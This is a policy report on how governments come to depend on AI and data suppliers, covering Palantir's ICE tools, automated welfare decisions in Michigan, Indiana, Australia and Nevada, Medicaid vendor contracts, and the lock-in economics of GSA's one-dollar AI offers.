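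Some Michigan police departments were still deciding whether to use Draft One in October 2026, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026), which cites staff shortages and Axon's claim that the tool halves the time a report takes. In one very sensitive case, a Texas sheriff's office searched more than 80,000 cameras for a woman who had an abortion, then used Draft One to help write the report, partly to summarise a discussion of the legal implications (404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock*).

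Draft One should be fairly easy to give up for now, because officers still know how to write reports. Axon's cameras, evidence storage and records software, to which Draft One is an add-on, would be harder to replace. The risk of dependence would grow if cities hired fewer officers because of the time savings Axon promises. Its chief executive has suggested that Draft One could free up a quarter of an officer's time. If a city cut staff on that basis and then got the same results as Manchester, it would have fewer officers to do the same amount of paperwork.

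### How ICE came to rely on Palantir

Palantir has supplied US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) with its case management system for years. The system lets agents search a person's immigration history, employment, finances, location data and licence plates at once, according to AFSC (2026), a Quaker organisation that campaigns against the company. In April 2025 ICE modified an existing contract to add ImmigrationOS, a $30 million platform. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the platform is meant to find people whom ICE wants to remove first, track those who leave on their own, and organise deportations. In October 2025 ICE placed a $29.9 million order to continue the work (Jamison, 2025).

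ICE's officers also use a Palantir app called ELITE, which shows possible targets on a map, compiles a dossier on each and scores how likely an address is to be current. It appeared on deportation officers' phones during the enforcement surge in Minneapolis last winter. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) cites ICE officials as saying that the app is now standard on those phones and that new officers can use it before their background checks are complete. Loftus also reports that the government never published the legally required privacy assessment.

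ICE chose Palantir for ImmigrationOS without competition, citing urgency and saying that only Palantir could deliver it. Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026), in *From Records to Raids*, give the best argument for this decision, which is that Palantir already knew ICE's systems and a new platform had to work with them. They also point out that if an agency's reliance on a supplier makes that supplier the only practical choice, the agency can use each purchase to justify the next indefinitely. The Army reasoned much the same way when it bought Maven licences. In October 2026 ICE went further and cancelled a $5 million to $10 million competition for a system that tracks visa screening. It moved the system to Palantir's Foundry platform instead and gave no price or schedule, according to Tang (2026), in *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition*.

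It is less clear how far ICE relies on an AI provider. Older statistical methods can match and score addresses without a language model. Palantir, the integrator, is the company that would be hard to replace, as it is with Maven.

The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, has classified ELITE as not "high impact", so it is exempt from the risk controls that federal policy requires for high-impact AI. The department describes ELITE as a tool for producing standardised addresses, not as a principal basis for legally significant decisions. But Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues cite sworn testimony from officers that ICE also uses it to find "target rich" areas. Officers might pick a neighbourhood because ELITE's map shows many possible targets there, then stop and arrest a man who was never on the map. ELITE would not be the principal basis for his arrest, but the officers would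 not have been there without it. His lawyer would have trouble showing this, because the arrest record would probably describe only the stop.

A reasonable argument for the app is that immigration officers need to find people, and accurate addresses should mean fewer visits to the wrong house. That benefit depends on how often the addresses are right, and Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no public information about the system's accuracy.

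### Medical records as deportation leads

To find people to deport, ELITE uses some of the addresses that Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, collects to provide medical cover. More than 20 states sued over this sharing. In December 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria allowed part of it, letting health officials give ICE certain details, such as home addresses and dates of birth, about immigrants from those states who lacked lawful status.

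In January 2026 the officials sent far more than that. One file covered millions of people, including some who were in the country legally, and ICE passed it on to Palantir. Another, about refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens. After the government admitted the errors, Chhabria paused the sharing in late May. In July the government revealed that health officials had accidentally sent ICE the larger file again. ICE deleted it, then found in a wider search that about six users still had copies from January. An ICE official told the court that the agency could not guarantee it had found every version (NHPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026)).

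Palantir replied that its customers control their own data and that it had purged the file on the government's instruction. When the states asked for proof that contractors had deleted it, the government said ICE staff had removed the file from a chat where they had shared it, which is thin evidence. Although a judge can stop a further transfer within a day, it is hard to confirm that every copy from an earlier transfer is gone. ICE said that the file it received the second time had not been used for law enforcement.

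The case shows that a large plaintiff can use the courts to find out how officials reuse data, by making them answer questions under oath. Someone ICE arrests at home is much less likely to manage this. If ELITE counts as a "matching program" under a federal privacy law, ICE must notify people and let them check their information before acting against them, and the agencies involved must have a formal agreement. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no public record of such an agreement and no clear sign that ICE had notified anyone, but they are not certain that the law applies.

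In August 2026, records showed that ICE planned to pay LexisNexis, a company that sells personal information, for data to put into a Palantir system (Cox, 2026, *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir*). In October, *ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel's Palantir, new documents show* (Knutson, 2026) reported that ICE had also given Palantir voter data, which Palantir was preparing to add to a tool it had built for ICE. Each new source of data makes Palantir's platform more useful to officers and harder for a rival to reproduce.

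### What the German court required

Police in the German state of Hesse use Hessendata, a platform based on Palantir's Gotham software. A 2018 state law gave them the power to analyse data with it, and the civil liberties group GFF and other organisations challenged the law in 2019. On 16 February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that this power and a similar one in Hamburg were unconstitutional (*Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023)).

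The *Judgment of the First Senate of 16 February 2023* is based on the constitutional right to decide how others use one's personal data. The court held that automated analysis of stored data interferes with that right for everyone whose data the police process, not just for suspects. How serious the interference is depends partly on how intrusively the police obtained the data, and using data for a new purpose needs its own justification. For example, a woman who reports a burglary might give the police her phone number for that investigation. If software later uses the number to link her to a suspect in another case, the police have used it for a new purpose, even though they held it lawfully.

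The court required a law that limits when police may use such software, but did not ban it. There must be an "identifiable danger", according to DW's *German court says police use of crime data tech 'unlawful'* (2023). Hesse had to amend its law. Its police had used the platform to investigate serious crime, which is the strongest argument for it, since the records that would reveal a planned attack may sit in several databases that no officer would think to compare. The ruling leaves room for that use, but much less for a general power to search everyone's records in case something turns up.

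Bavaria was planning its own platform, VeRA, and its interior minister responded to the ruling by promising a specific legal basis for it. He also promised to tell the state parliament the results of an independent review of the software's source code, according to Euro Security (2023). Reviewers can check the code for hidden functions or ways for outsiders to access the data, but their findings cannot show which records an investigator later searches, or why. A defendant would still need access to the police's own logs for that.

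German legislators nevertheless have a clearer role than their US counterparts had with ELITE. They must set out in a public law which data the police may combine and for what purpose, and a court can review that law without anyone first proving that a particular search harmed them. GFF has brought further challenges to police use of automated analysis, and some are still pending.

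## Benefits administration: from failed welfare contracts to language models

Someone who loses a benefit because of a program's mistake should receive a written decision and a right to appeal. A person stopped by police usually has neither, so accountability gaps should be smaller in benefits offices than in policing. But an appeal helps only if the notice explains the decision and the official hearing the case reviews it afresh. Suppliers now sell software for both the notice and the review.

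### From application to appeal

The new work requirement for Medicaid health insurance in the US shows how a benefits decision works. From 2027, most states must check whether certain adults worked, studied or volunteered for 80 hours in a month, earned more than $580, or qualify for an exemption, such as being "medically frail". The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Assessing the Medicaid Work Requirement Vendor Landscape* describes what suppliers offer for most of the steps below. The last row comes from Nevada's unemployment office.

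| Step | What the office does | What a supplier's system can do |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Collects the facts that the rules require | Runs the online form and rejects blurry uploads |
| Evidence | Checks those facts against records and documents | Fetches payroll data, sorts documents and extracts the hours worked |
| Determination | Applies the rules to the facts | Decides whether the person complies and passes the answer to the state |
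| Notice | Tells the person the result and the reasons | Writes and sends letters and texts |
| Appeal | Hears the person and rules on the case | Summarises the record and drafts the ruling |

A mistake at an early step can be invisible later. Suppose a cleaner uploads a timesheet for 86 hours and the software reads it as 36. The program that applies the rules then correctly finds that 36 is less than 80. A caseworker who checks only the determination will see nothing wrong, because it fits the recorded facts. She would have to open the image of the timesheet to find the error.

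Some suppliers build the rules into their own product, which makes the compliance decision, while others send the facts to the state's system, which decides. The first arrangement may save the state work at the start, but a state that later changes supplier will have to rebuild the rules elsewhere.

### Indiana, Michigan and Australia

Indiana hired IBM to modernise its welfare eligibility system under a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract, but ended the contract less than three years in, as the Indiana Supreme Court (2019) recounts. Applicants had waited too long for appointments and decisions, and IBM had mishandled documents and lost many staff, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Justices*. IBM partly blamed the recession and the floods of 2008.

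Indiana and IBM sued each other. In 2012 the trial judge said that "neither party deserves to win" and found that Indiana had not proved a material breach, meaning one serious enough to defeat the purpose of the contract. His award brought the total the state owed IBM to $52 million, Law360 (2012) reported. The appeals court did find a material breach, holding that the contract's central purpose was to serve poor people in a way that complied with federal law, and that IBM had failed at this after 36 months and $437 million (The Indiana Lawyer's *Appeals court*). The state's supreme court agreed in 2016. Even with a contract this large, judges disagreed about which of its promises mattered most, which illustrates the problem of incomplete contracts.

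In 2019 the supreme court let stand an award of $125 million to the state, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services (2019). Indiana had shown that a government can dismiss a supplier and win damages, but the process took ten years. The state still owed IBM $40 million for the right to take over some of the company's subcontracts. The damages covered the state's losses and did not compensate families who had waited months for food aid.

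Michigan's unemployment agency let its software, MiDAS, make some fraud findings without any staff involvement. Between late 2013 and mid-2015, the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The agency later reviewed more than 20,000 of the fully automated findings, and Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that 93 per cent were wrong.

The agency then began reviewing about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 per cent, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Staff may have prevented many errors, or they may have handled easier cases, but nearly half of the reviewed findings were still wrong.

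In 72 per cent of those reversals, the agency had averaged a person's quarterly wages. A man who earned $6,500 in the first month of a quarter and then lost his job would seem to have earned $500 in each of its 13 weeks. His truthful claims for the later weeks would look like fraud. A clerk who saw only the averaged figure would have had little reason to doubt it.

The people accused also had trouble defending themselves. In 2016 the state's auditor found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better (FOX 17, *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency’s alleged shortcomings*, 2016). The agency had stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, but it kept the software for years. Bridge Michigan reports that the agency eventually chose the consulting firm Deloitte to replace MiDAS for $78 million, and expected the new system to be running in two years.

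Australia made the same mistake without a private supplier in charge. Under Robodebt, a scheme that began in 2015, officials took a welfare recipient's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If the average did not match what the person had reported, the government demanded repayment unless the person could disprove the debt. Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people, of which it had collected about A$751 million.

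Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, and from 2017 members of the welfare appeals tribunal ruled against it in individual cases. The department did not appeal these rulings and kept sending demands until 2019. An appeal could have led to a public ruling against the whole scheme. A royal commission investigated in public only after a change of government. For most of those years, then, the state alone had created the accountability gap that recipients faced.

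A private supplier may improve accountability in one respect, because the state can sue it. Indiana recovered money from IBM, while Australian taxpayers funded the refunds and compensation for Robodebt.

The averaging schemes in Michigan and Australia used simple arithmetic in place of payslips, which are slow to read. Language models can read payslips quickly, so a benefits office that used one for this purpose could avoid the error that caused most of the harm in both places, provided it still asked people for the documents.

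### Nevada's appeal rulings

Nevada's employment department has hired Google to provide software that drafts rulings on unemployment benefit appeals. The software takes the hearing transcript and documents, looks up state law and past appeals, and writes a recommended ruling with reasons. The referee, the state employee who holds the hearing, must approve it. If the referee disagrees, they rewrite the ruling and the department investigates the difference, according to Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*.

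Nevada's project to use AI for unemployment appeals grew out of a sales call in 2023. State officials approved the contract in August 2024, and its total price has reached $2.6 million. The contract requires the tool to produce drafts that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten. In tests, the tool sometimes cited the wrong law and overlooked documents. These faults delayed its launch, but the department's director, Christopher Sewell, says his staff have fixed both (The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*).

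The department tested the software on old appeals. If it graded the software's drafts against the original rulings, a draft that repeated a referee's mistake would count as correct. In a fairer test, experienced referees would decide the same cases again without seeing the drafts.

Officials have given inconsistent accounts of the results. In May 2025 the department's chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, said the tool was already in use and had made the process four times faster (Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025)). That September, the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry, claimed that the tool had cut turnaround time by up to 75 per cent, an equivalent figure. But in March 2026 The Nevada Independent reported that the launch was still weeks away, so the earlier figures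 probably came from tests or estimates.

The tool did not clear most of Nevada's backlog either. More than 40,000 appeals were waiting after the pandemic, and Sewell said staff had reduced this to fewer than 5,000 by the time of Gizmodo's 2024 report, about a month after the state approved the contract.

The time saved depends on the case. The software takes up to five minutes, and a department spokesperson said review would add 10 to 30, for a total of roughly 15 to 35 minutes. Without the tool, a ruling takes from 10 minutes to several hours. The simplest cases could take longer than before, and most of the savings would come from complex cases, which also contain the most to check. Stanfield had earlier estimated that review would take only three to five minutes.

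A referee can often check a draft ruling properly in less time than it takes to write one. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, therefore went too far in telling Gizmodo that the tool saves time only if the review is very cursory. Nevada's referees are also better placed than most reviewers because they heard the witnesses themselves. But a hearing can last five hours, and a referee who reads a confidently worded draft before deciding whom to believe may adopt its conclusion. The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece by the consultant Bryan Driscoll, adds that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts will look like the cause of delays.

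A missed error at this stage is unusually hard to correct. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at the same legal aid group, points out that a Nevada court cannot substitute its own judgment for a referee's on questions of fact. If the software invents a warning from an employer and the referee signs the ruling, a court may have to accept that the employer gave the warning. Driscoll writes that claimants cannot opt out and may not know that the software drafted their ruling, so they would have no particular reason to look for such an error.

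For now, Nevada could easily give up the tool, since its referees wrote every ruling themselves until recently. The department has already abandoned another AI project for invoices because it did not deliver what officials expected. But Stanfield also told Route Fifty that referees would not need to research the law as intensively, and that the tool could help train them. If a generation of referees learns the job with the tool, giving it up will be much harder.

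### How many errors get past a reviewer

The officials' figures cover speed and the accuracy of the drafts. They leave out the share of wrong drafts that referees catch, which matters just as much. The number of wrong rulings that go out is:

*wrong rulings = drafts × share of drafts that are wrong × (1 − share of errors caught)*

A hypothetical referee reviews 20 drafts a week for 50 weeks, or 1,000 a year, and never introduces an error into a correct draft. If one draft in ten is wrong, as Nevada's contract allows, 100 of those drafts are wrong. If the referee catches 80 of them, 20 rulings will be wrong. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

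| Errors caught | 10% of drafts wrong | 5% wrong | 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 wrong rulings | 10 | 4 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 10 |
| 20% | 80 | 40 | 16 |

A more accurate model can lead to more wrong rulings if the referee checks its drafts less carefully. When 10 per cent of drafts are wrong, the referee sees two bad ones a week and has reason to stay alert. At 5 per cent, the referee sees only one a week. If the referee then relaxes and catches 20 per cent of the errors instead of 80, wrong rulings rise from 20 to 40 a year, even though the model makes half as many mistakes. At 2 per cent, even the careless referee lets through only 16.

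The same calculation can be applied to review time. Spending 30 minutes on each draft takes 500 hours a year, and spending 10 minutes takes 167. If one draft in ten is wrong and the shorter review catches 50 per cent of errors instead of 80, the office saves 333 hours and issues 30 more wrong rulings. That is about 11 hours saved for each additional person who gets a wrong answer.

Whether this is acceptable depends on how the office performed before. If referees working alone got 5 per cent of rulings wrong, a tool that gets 10 per cent wrong needs a reviewer who catches at least half its errors to match that rate. Delay also does harm, because a claimant who wins after nine months has spent nine months without the money. An office with 40,000 appeals waiting might reasonably accept a few more errors to clear them, especially if it makes wrong rulings easy to reopen.

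An office can measure the share of errors in AI drafts that its referees catch. It could put known errors into some drafts, as Axon's software for police reports can, or have a second referee decide a random sample of cases without seeing the drafts. Nevada's plan to investigate disagreements between referees and the drafts is useful, but it will only find errors that a referee has already noticed.

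### Maryland and Britain: advice instead of rulings

Maryland announced a partnership with Anthropic in November 2025. According to Anthropic, state staff process more than 150,000 documents a month by hand for assistance programmes. Caseworkers would use Claude to check these documents, confirm eligibility and get guidance on complex cases. A Claude-based assistant would also help residents apply. The company gave no figures for accuracy or the time caseworkers would spend on review.

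Katie Savage, Maryland's information technology secretary, later described a more modest role for Claude. She told The Banner in March 2026 that it "won't necessarily be used to process benefits directly", but would give state workers a chatbot and a store of knowledge about new federal rules. Under that description, caseworkers would still make every decision.

Code for America (2026), a non-profit that works on public services, is building a chatbot with Anthropic to guide caseworkers through the rules of SNAP, the federal food aid programme. A caseworker might ask how a change in income affects a client, and the tool would answer from regulations and state manuals (Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026)). This could be an improvement on searching a long manual while a client waits. But caseworkers usually ask about a rule because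 they don't know the answer, which makes them poor judges of whether the reply is right. If the tool misreads a rule, caseworkers across a state could repeat the mistake in every case the rule affects. Linking each answer to the passage it relies on would let them check it in seconds.

Maryland's payment error rate for food aid, which counts both overpayments and underpayments, was 35.56 per cent in 2022. By the 2025 financial year it had fallen to 13.08 per cent, according to the Maryland Department of Human Services' *Maryland Delivers Nation-Leading Turnaround in SNAP Payment Accuracy* (2026). That financial year ended before the state announced its partnership with Anthropic, so the partnership cannot explain the improvement. The department had hired nearly 200 caseworkers and supervisors, increased training and redesigned its forms (Conduit Street's *Maryland Significantly Reduces SNAP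 Payment Error Rate* (2026)). Any evaluation of whether a model improves accuracy in Maryland should compare it with what more staff can do.

States now have a strong financial reason to try both. A 2025 federal law makes them pay part of the cost of food aid if their error rate is above 6 per cent, which could cost Maryland up to $240 million a year (Southern Maryland Chronicle's *State eyes AI for benefits efficiency* (2026)). Michigan, under the same pressure, has brought in an AI tool to read every food aid case before payment and pick out those most likely to contain errors. An official quoted in the Daily Press' *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) said it also targets the cases "most likely for fraud". Choosing cases for a person to examine is much safer than what MiDAS did, as long as staff don't treat a flag as proof of error or fraud.

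Maryland does not yet seem to depend on Claude. When the Trump administration turned against Anthropic in early 2026, Savage said the project was using no federal money and that the state would "redirect" if new federal rules required it. Private grants worth $825,000 had paid for the work. Changing course would be harder once caseworkers relied on Claude to process 150,000 documents a month.

The UK government has chosen a use even further removed from benefits decisions. Its technology department selected Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, initially for job seekers. The assistant will give career advice, explain what support is available and direct people to the right service. Use is optional, and officials planned to start a pilot in 2026 (Futurescot's *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool*). Anthropic says users will control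 what the assistant remembers about them, and that the government should be able to maintain the system independently.

The assistant will not rule on anyone's entitlement, so a mistake should do less harm than one in Nevada, but it may be harder to correct. If the assistant wrongly tells a carer that she cannot get a benefit and she never applies, she has no official decision to appeal. The pilot should therefore measure how often people fail to claim what they are owed, as well as whether they like the answers.

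### The Medicaid contracts

The Medicaid work requirement shows how much states already depend on integrators, whichever AI models those companies use. Most states pay contractors to build and run the systems that determine Medicaid eligibility. Deloitte and Gainwell each work with more than two dozen states, according to Healthcare Dive. When Congress passed the requirement in 2025, states had to ask these companies what it would cost to comply.

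Accenture estimated in March 2025 that adding Iowa's own planned work requirement would cost up to $7 million. By July, it estimated that implementing the federal law, which included other Medicaid changes, would cost $20.3 million. Estimates for five states totalled at least $45.6 million (KFF Health News' *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law*). The federal government pays 90 per cent of the cost of developing these systems and 75 per cent of running them, which gives states less reason to bargain hard or build their own.

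The federal Medicaid agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), tried to bargain for all the states. Ten companies promised more than $600 million in free and discounted products, according to CMS's *Medicaid Technology Companies Pledge $600M in Savings to Support Community Engagement*. States had estimated that they would spend $3 million to $10 million each, according to Fierce Healthcare's *10 Medicaid vendors pledge $600M in discounted, free services*. Even at $10 million each, the 42 states and the District of Columbia would spend only $430 million in total, so the savings must include products that states had not planned to buy.

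Vermont's experience shows that a discount can be worth little to a state that is locked in. Its contractor, Optum, offered a lower price on one module, but an official told KFF Health News that using it would mean "moving to a new system when we don't have to".

States have alternatives. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities describes OSCER, a reporting tool whose code anyone may use for free, and Emmy, a federal tool that lets applicants share their income records. But Emmy gets its data through a private company, Argyle, and Equifax, which charges about $15 per income report, has exclusive contracts with some payroll companies. A state could own all its software and still need a private supplier to find out what people earn, much as the Pentagon owns Maven's data but not the connections that make it useful.

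The products use AI mainly to process evidence, and several use it to sort documents and extract the hours worked. Some suppliers promise that caseworkers will oversee the results. Those caseworkers will be under pressure, because states have to ask for paperwork when they cannot check a fact automatically. In October 2026 Missouri had no automatic way to verify that a medical condition prevents someone from working, and Louisiana could not yet confirm who was enrolled in school (Political Wire's *States Not Ready for Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026), quoting Politico). Someone who is exempt could lose health cover because the software misread a doctor's letter and nobody had time to check it.

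The contractors are only partly to blame for the rush. Federal rules issued in June 2026 disrupted months of work on state systems (Pradhan and Liss, *Trump's Medicaid Work Rules Force States To Scrap Plans and Rework Systems*, 2026). Under its earlier work requirement, Georgia spent $55 million on verification alone and enrolled only a fraction of those eligible (Axios, *New Medicaid work rules put states in a bind*, 2025).

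On 13 November 2026 the federal government gave states an optional six-month grace period for enforcing the Medicaid work requirement. *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months* (Landi, 2026) reports that participating states can run their new systems until 30 June 2027 without ending anyone's cover for failing the requirement. They could use the time to have caseworkers decide a random sample of cases by hand and compare their decisions with the software's. Michigan made such checks only after accusing tens of thousands of people of fraud.

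## One-dollar AI for civilian agencies: how a discount can become lock-in

A discount was worth little to Vermont because the state was already locked in to another product, but a discount can also create lock-in. In August 2025 the US General Services Administration (GSA) began offering federal agencies leading AI models for a dollar or less through OneGov, a programme that negotiates one price for the whole government. The first offers ran out in autumn 2026, and agencies then had to pay substantial sums for tools their staff had been using for months.

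### Who offered what

OpenAI made the first offer. For $1 a year, an agency could give all its staff ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations (GSA, 2025). At the earlier government price of $191 per user, an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. Anthropic followed within a week with an offer that also covered Congress and the courts. Google, the AI search company Perplexity and Elon Musk's xAI charged even less. GSA's *OneGov IT* describes a larger Microsoft package that included the Copilot assistant free for the first year.

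The current terms appear in GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list whose title stands for "super intelligence", the agency's new name for AI.

| Provider | First offer | Terms on 25 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency for a year | 50% off usage until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 for up to a year | 40% off usage until January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
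| xAI | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | $0.25 per agency until March 2027 |

Agencies had good reason to accept the discounts. Laura Stanton, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, said they had wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy purchase. With several products available for almost nothing, an agency could compare them on its own work. GSA also denies that OneGov creates lock-in, noting that agencies remain free to choose other products, though switching may be expensive.

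By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders that gave about 3.4 million people access to the tools, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. Far fewer may have used them. OpenAI, for example, counted just over 1 million users across federal, state and local government. GSA later put the savings from its AI deals at $1.4 billion, or $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees who by then had access. GSA probably measured those savings against list prices, which few agencies would have paid for every employee.

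GSA was still working on its standard data terms seven months after the first deals. Its draft would have given the government ownership of data connected with the AI it buys, including "enhancements" to AI systems, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). OpenAI's new agreement includes GSA's AI terms. It also requires the company to report usage and savings figures to GSA, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026). Those figures should help GSA negotiate the next renewal, since it is hard to bargain over a product without knowing how much staff use it.

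### From a dollar to a metered bill

Anthropic's offer nearly ended early. After President Trump's February 2026 order against the company, GSA removed Claude from its purchasing schedule and an official declared the OneGov deal terminated, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). GSA restored Claude about a week after Judge Lin paused the ban in March.

When the dollar offers expired, OpenAI and Anthropic began charging by the token, a fragment of text. OpenAI's new price took effect on 1 October. The company also waived a monthly licence fee of $15 per user, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. Anthropic extended its dollar offer by a month and then announced its own discount on 27 October. Neither company requires a minimum purchase.

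The new prices are much higher than a dollar but well below list price, so there is no sign yet of suppliers overcharging locked-in customers. However, the discounts don't cap the bill. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, cites analysts who warn that per-token charges are hard to predict and that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. Agencies that used to pay a flat one-dollar fee now have to decide whose use is worth paying for.

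About 500 federal, state and local organisations use Claude, and usage in federal civilian agencies rose about 20-fold in a year, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026). Most of that growth came while the product was nearly free, so it is weak evidence of what agencies will pay. Public figures on cancellations are lacking, and two months at the new prices is too short to judge whether agencies will keep paying.

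The best evidence of lock-in comes from the health department, which gave all its staff access to Claude in December 2025. On 19 October 2026 it announced that it would buy Claude without competition to keep the service running after the dollar offer ended. Alder (2026), in *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, quotes the department's stated need for "continuity of the existing Claude deployment". That reasoning is circular, because only Anthropic can meet a requirement to keep using Claude. ChatGPT and Gemini also offer the functions that the department listed, such as chat, drafting and summarising.

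Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, told Alder that the notice looked like an admission of dependence. "Lock-in" is probably a better word than "dependence", because the department could do this work with another model if it accepted the disruption. One of its agencies, the Food and Drug Administration, began moving its Elsa chatbot from Claude to Gemini after Trump's order. The department describes the award as a stopgap until it can hold a competition among several suppliers. The lock-in will be brief if the department holds that competition soon and a rival has a real chance of winning.

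### Why a supplier would sell below cost

The economist Paul Klemperer developed much of the theory behind such offers in the 1980s and 1990s. In a 2007 survey, *Coordination and Lock-In*, Joseph Farrell and Klemperer call the pattern "bargains-then-ripoffs". A supplier sells cheaply to win customers, then raises the price once leaving has become expensive.

Suppose an agency pays its current supplier *p* a year, and an equally good rival would charge *r*. Moving has a one-off cost of *S*, and the agency expects to use the replacement for *T* years. Staying costs *pT* and moving costs *rT + S*, so the agency saves money by staying as long as:

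*p ≤ r + S/T*

The supplier can therefore charge more than its rival by up to the switching cost divided by the remaining years. If the rival's product is better, the limit falls by whatever the improvement is worth to the agency each year. (The formula ignores interest, which would change the figures slightly.)

The table gives invented costs for an agency with 1,000 users that wants to change its AI provider.

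| What has to change | Work involved | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff habits | Each user spends three hours, at $60 an hour, learning the new product and moving saved projects | $180,000 |
| Prompts and agents | Staff rewrite instructions, and the automated tasks built on them, to suit the new model | $60,000 |
| Data connections | Engineers link the new model to files and databases | $80,000 |
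| Security approval | Officials clear the product to handle the agency's data | $50,000 |
| Retesting | Staff check the new model's answers on the agency's own cases | $30,000 |
| Total | | $400,000 |

If the rival charges $191 per user a year and the agency expects to stay with it for four years, the present supplier can charge up to $291, which is $100 more. Whether the dollar offer was a mistake depends on what the agency would otherwise have done. The next table compares two five-year options. In one, the agency takes the offer and then pays the highest price the supplier could charge for four years. In the other, it signs a contract fixed at $191 per user a year, which would cost $955,000 in total.

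| Switching cost | Highest yearly premium per user | Five-year cost after a $1 first year | Compared with the fixed contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $25 | $864,001 | $90,999 less |
| $200,000 | $50 | $964,001 | $9,001 more |
| $400,000 | $100 | $1,164,001 | $209,001 more |

The first year's discount is worth about $191,000, so the agency comes out ahead if its switching cost is lower than that. Competition can push suppliers towards a fair bargain. If two suppliers expect to earn a premium later, each has reason to offer a bigger initial discount, until the discount roughly equals the premium. The customer then pays about the normal price overall, but pays it later.

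Officials accept the discount before anyone knows the switching cost, which grows as staff find more uses for the product. Tillipman has argued that agencies face operating costs and lose bargaining power after the attractive initial price. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote in March 2026. She also points out that federal purchasing rules warn officials about below-cost offers.

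The renewals so far have been on better terms than she feared, and the theory suggests why. A supplier that charges everyone the same price can't raise it for locked-in customers without putting off new ones. OpenAI's new agreement is open to about 23 million federal, state and local employees, most of whom have never used the company's product at work. As long as OpenAI wants to attract these potential customers, the agencies it has already won get the low price too. That protection will weaken as fewer new customers remain, or if suppliers start to negotiate separately with each agency.

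Staff habits are the largest item in the example because that item grows with the number of users. Tillipman, who studies lock-in, joked that she would weep if she had to delete her Claude account and the projects in it. If an agency takes away a popular product, staff may keep using it on their own accounts, with less protection for government data. In a Thomson Reuters survey cited by FedScoop, 27 per cent of government professionals said they used AI tools that their organisation had not approved.

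GSA can reduce some of the other burdens of switching. It advises agencies to reuse security approvals that other agencies have granted, which could save months. But the federal office that vets cloud services says it has "an absolute minimum of support staff", so a supplier that lacks approval may wait a long time. Retesting is the easiest step to skip. If Nevada changed the model that drafts its unemployment rulings, the new drafts might look just as good but contain different mistakes, and the state would have to repeat its accuracy tests to find them.

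### Microsoft's free security upgrades

Microsoft had already shown how well a free trial can work on the US government. In 2021, after a series of cyberattacks, President Biden asked technology companies to help improve federal security. Microsoft promised $150 million in technical services and let agencies use its more advanced security tools free for up to a year. The tools came with the G5 licence, which retailed for nearly 60 per cent more than the G3 licence many employees had.

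Microsoft's salespeople had tried for years to sell the G5. Once the free period ended, the Pentagon and many civilian agencies began paying for it, ProPublica found. Former salespeople, most of them anonymous, said the company had expected agencies to pay because removing the tools would be so much work. One manager had asked staff to forecast which customers would do so. The salespeople also advised agencies to save money by dropping competitors' security products, which left the agencies without an alternative if they later wanted to leave.

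Microsoft says it was responding to an urgent government request and that agencies were free to buy elsewhere. It also says the attacks showed officials that their existing security was inadequate. That could explain some of the sales, since an agency may keep a product after a trial because it is good. But an agency that has dropped its other security products and rebuilt its systems around Microsoft's will find it hard to tell whether a competitor's are better.

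Microsoft had earlier offered agencies a year's free use of a tool for investigating attacks, but a low price alone was not enough to change what agencies used, and fewer took up the offer than the company had hoped. With its next offer, Microsoft also sent consultants to install the products and train staff.

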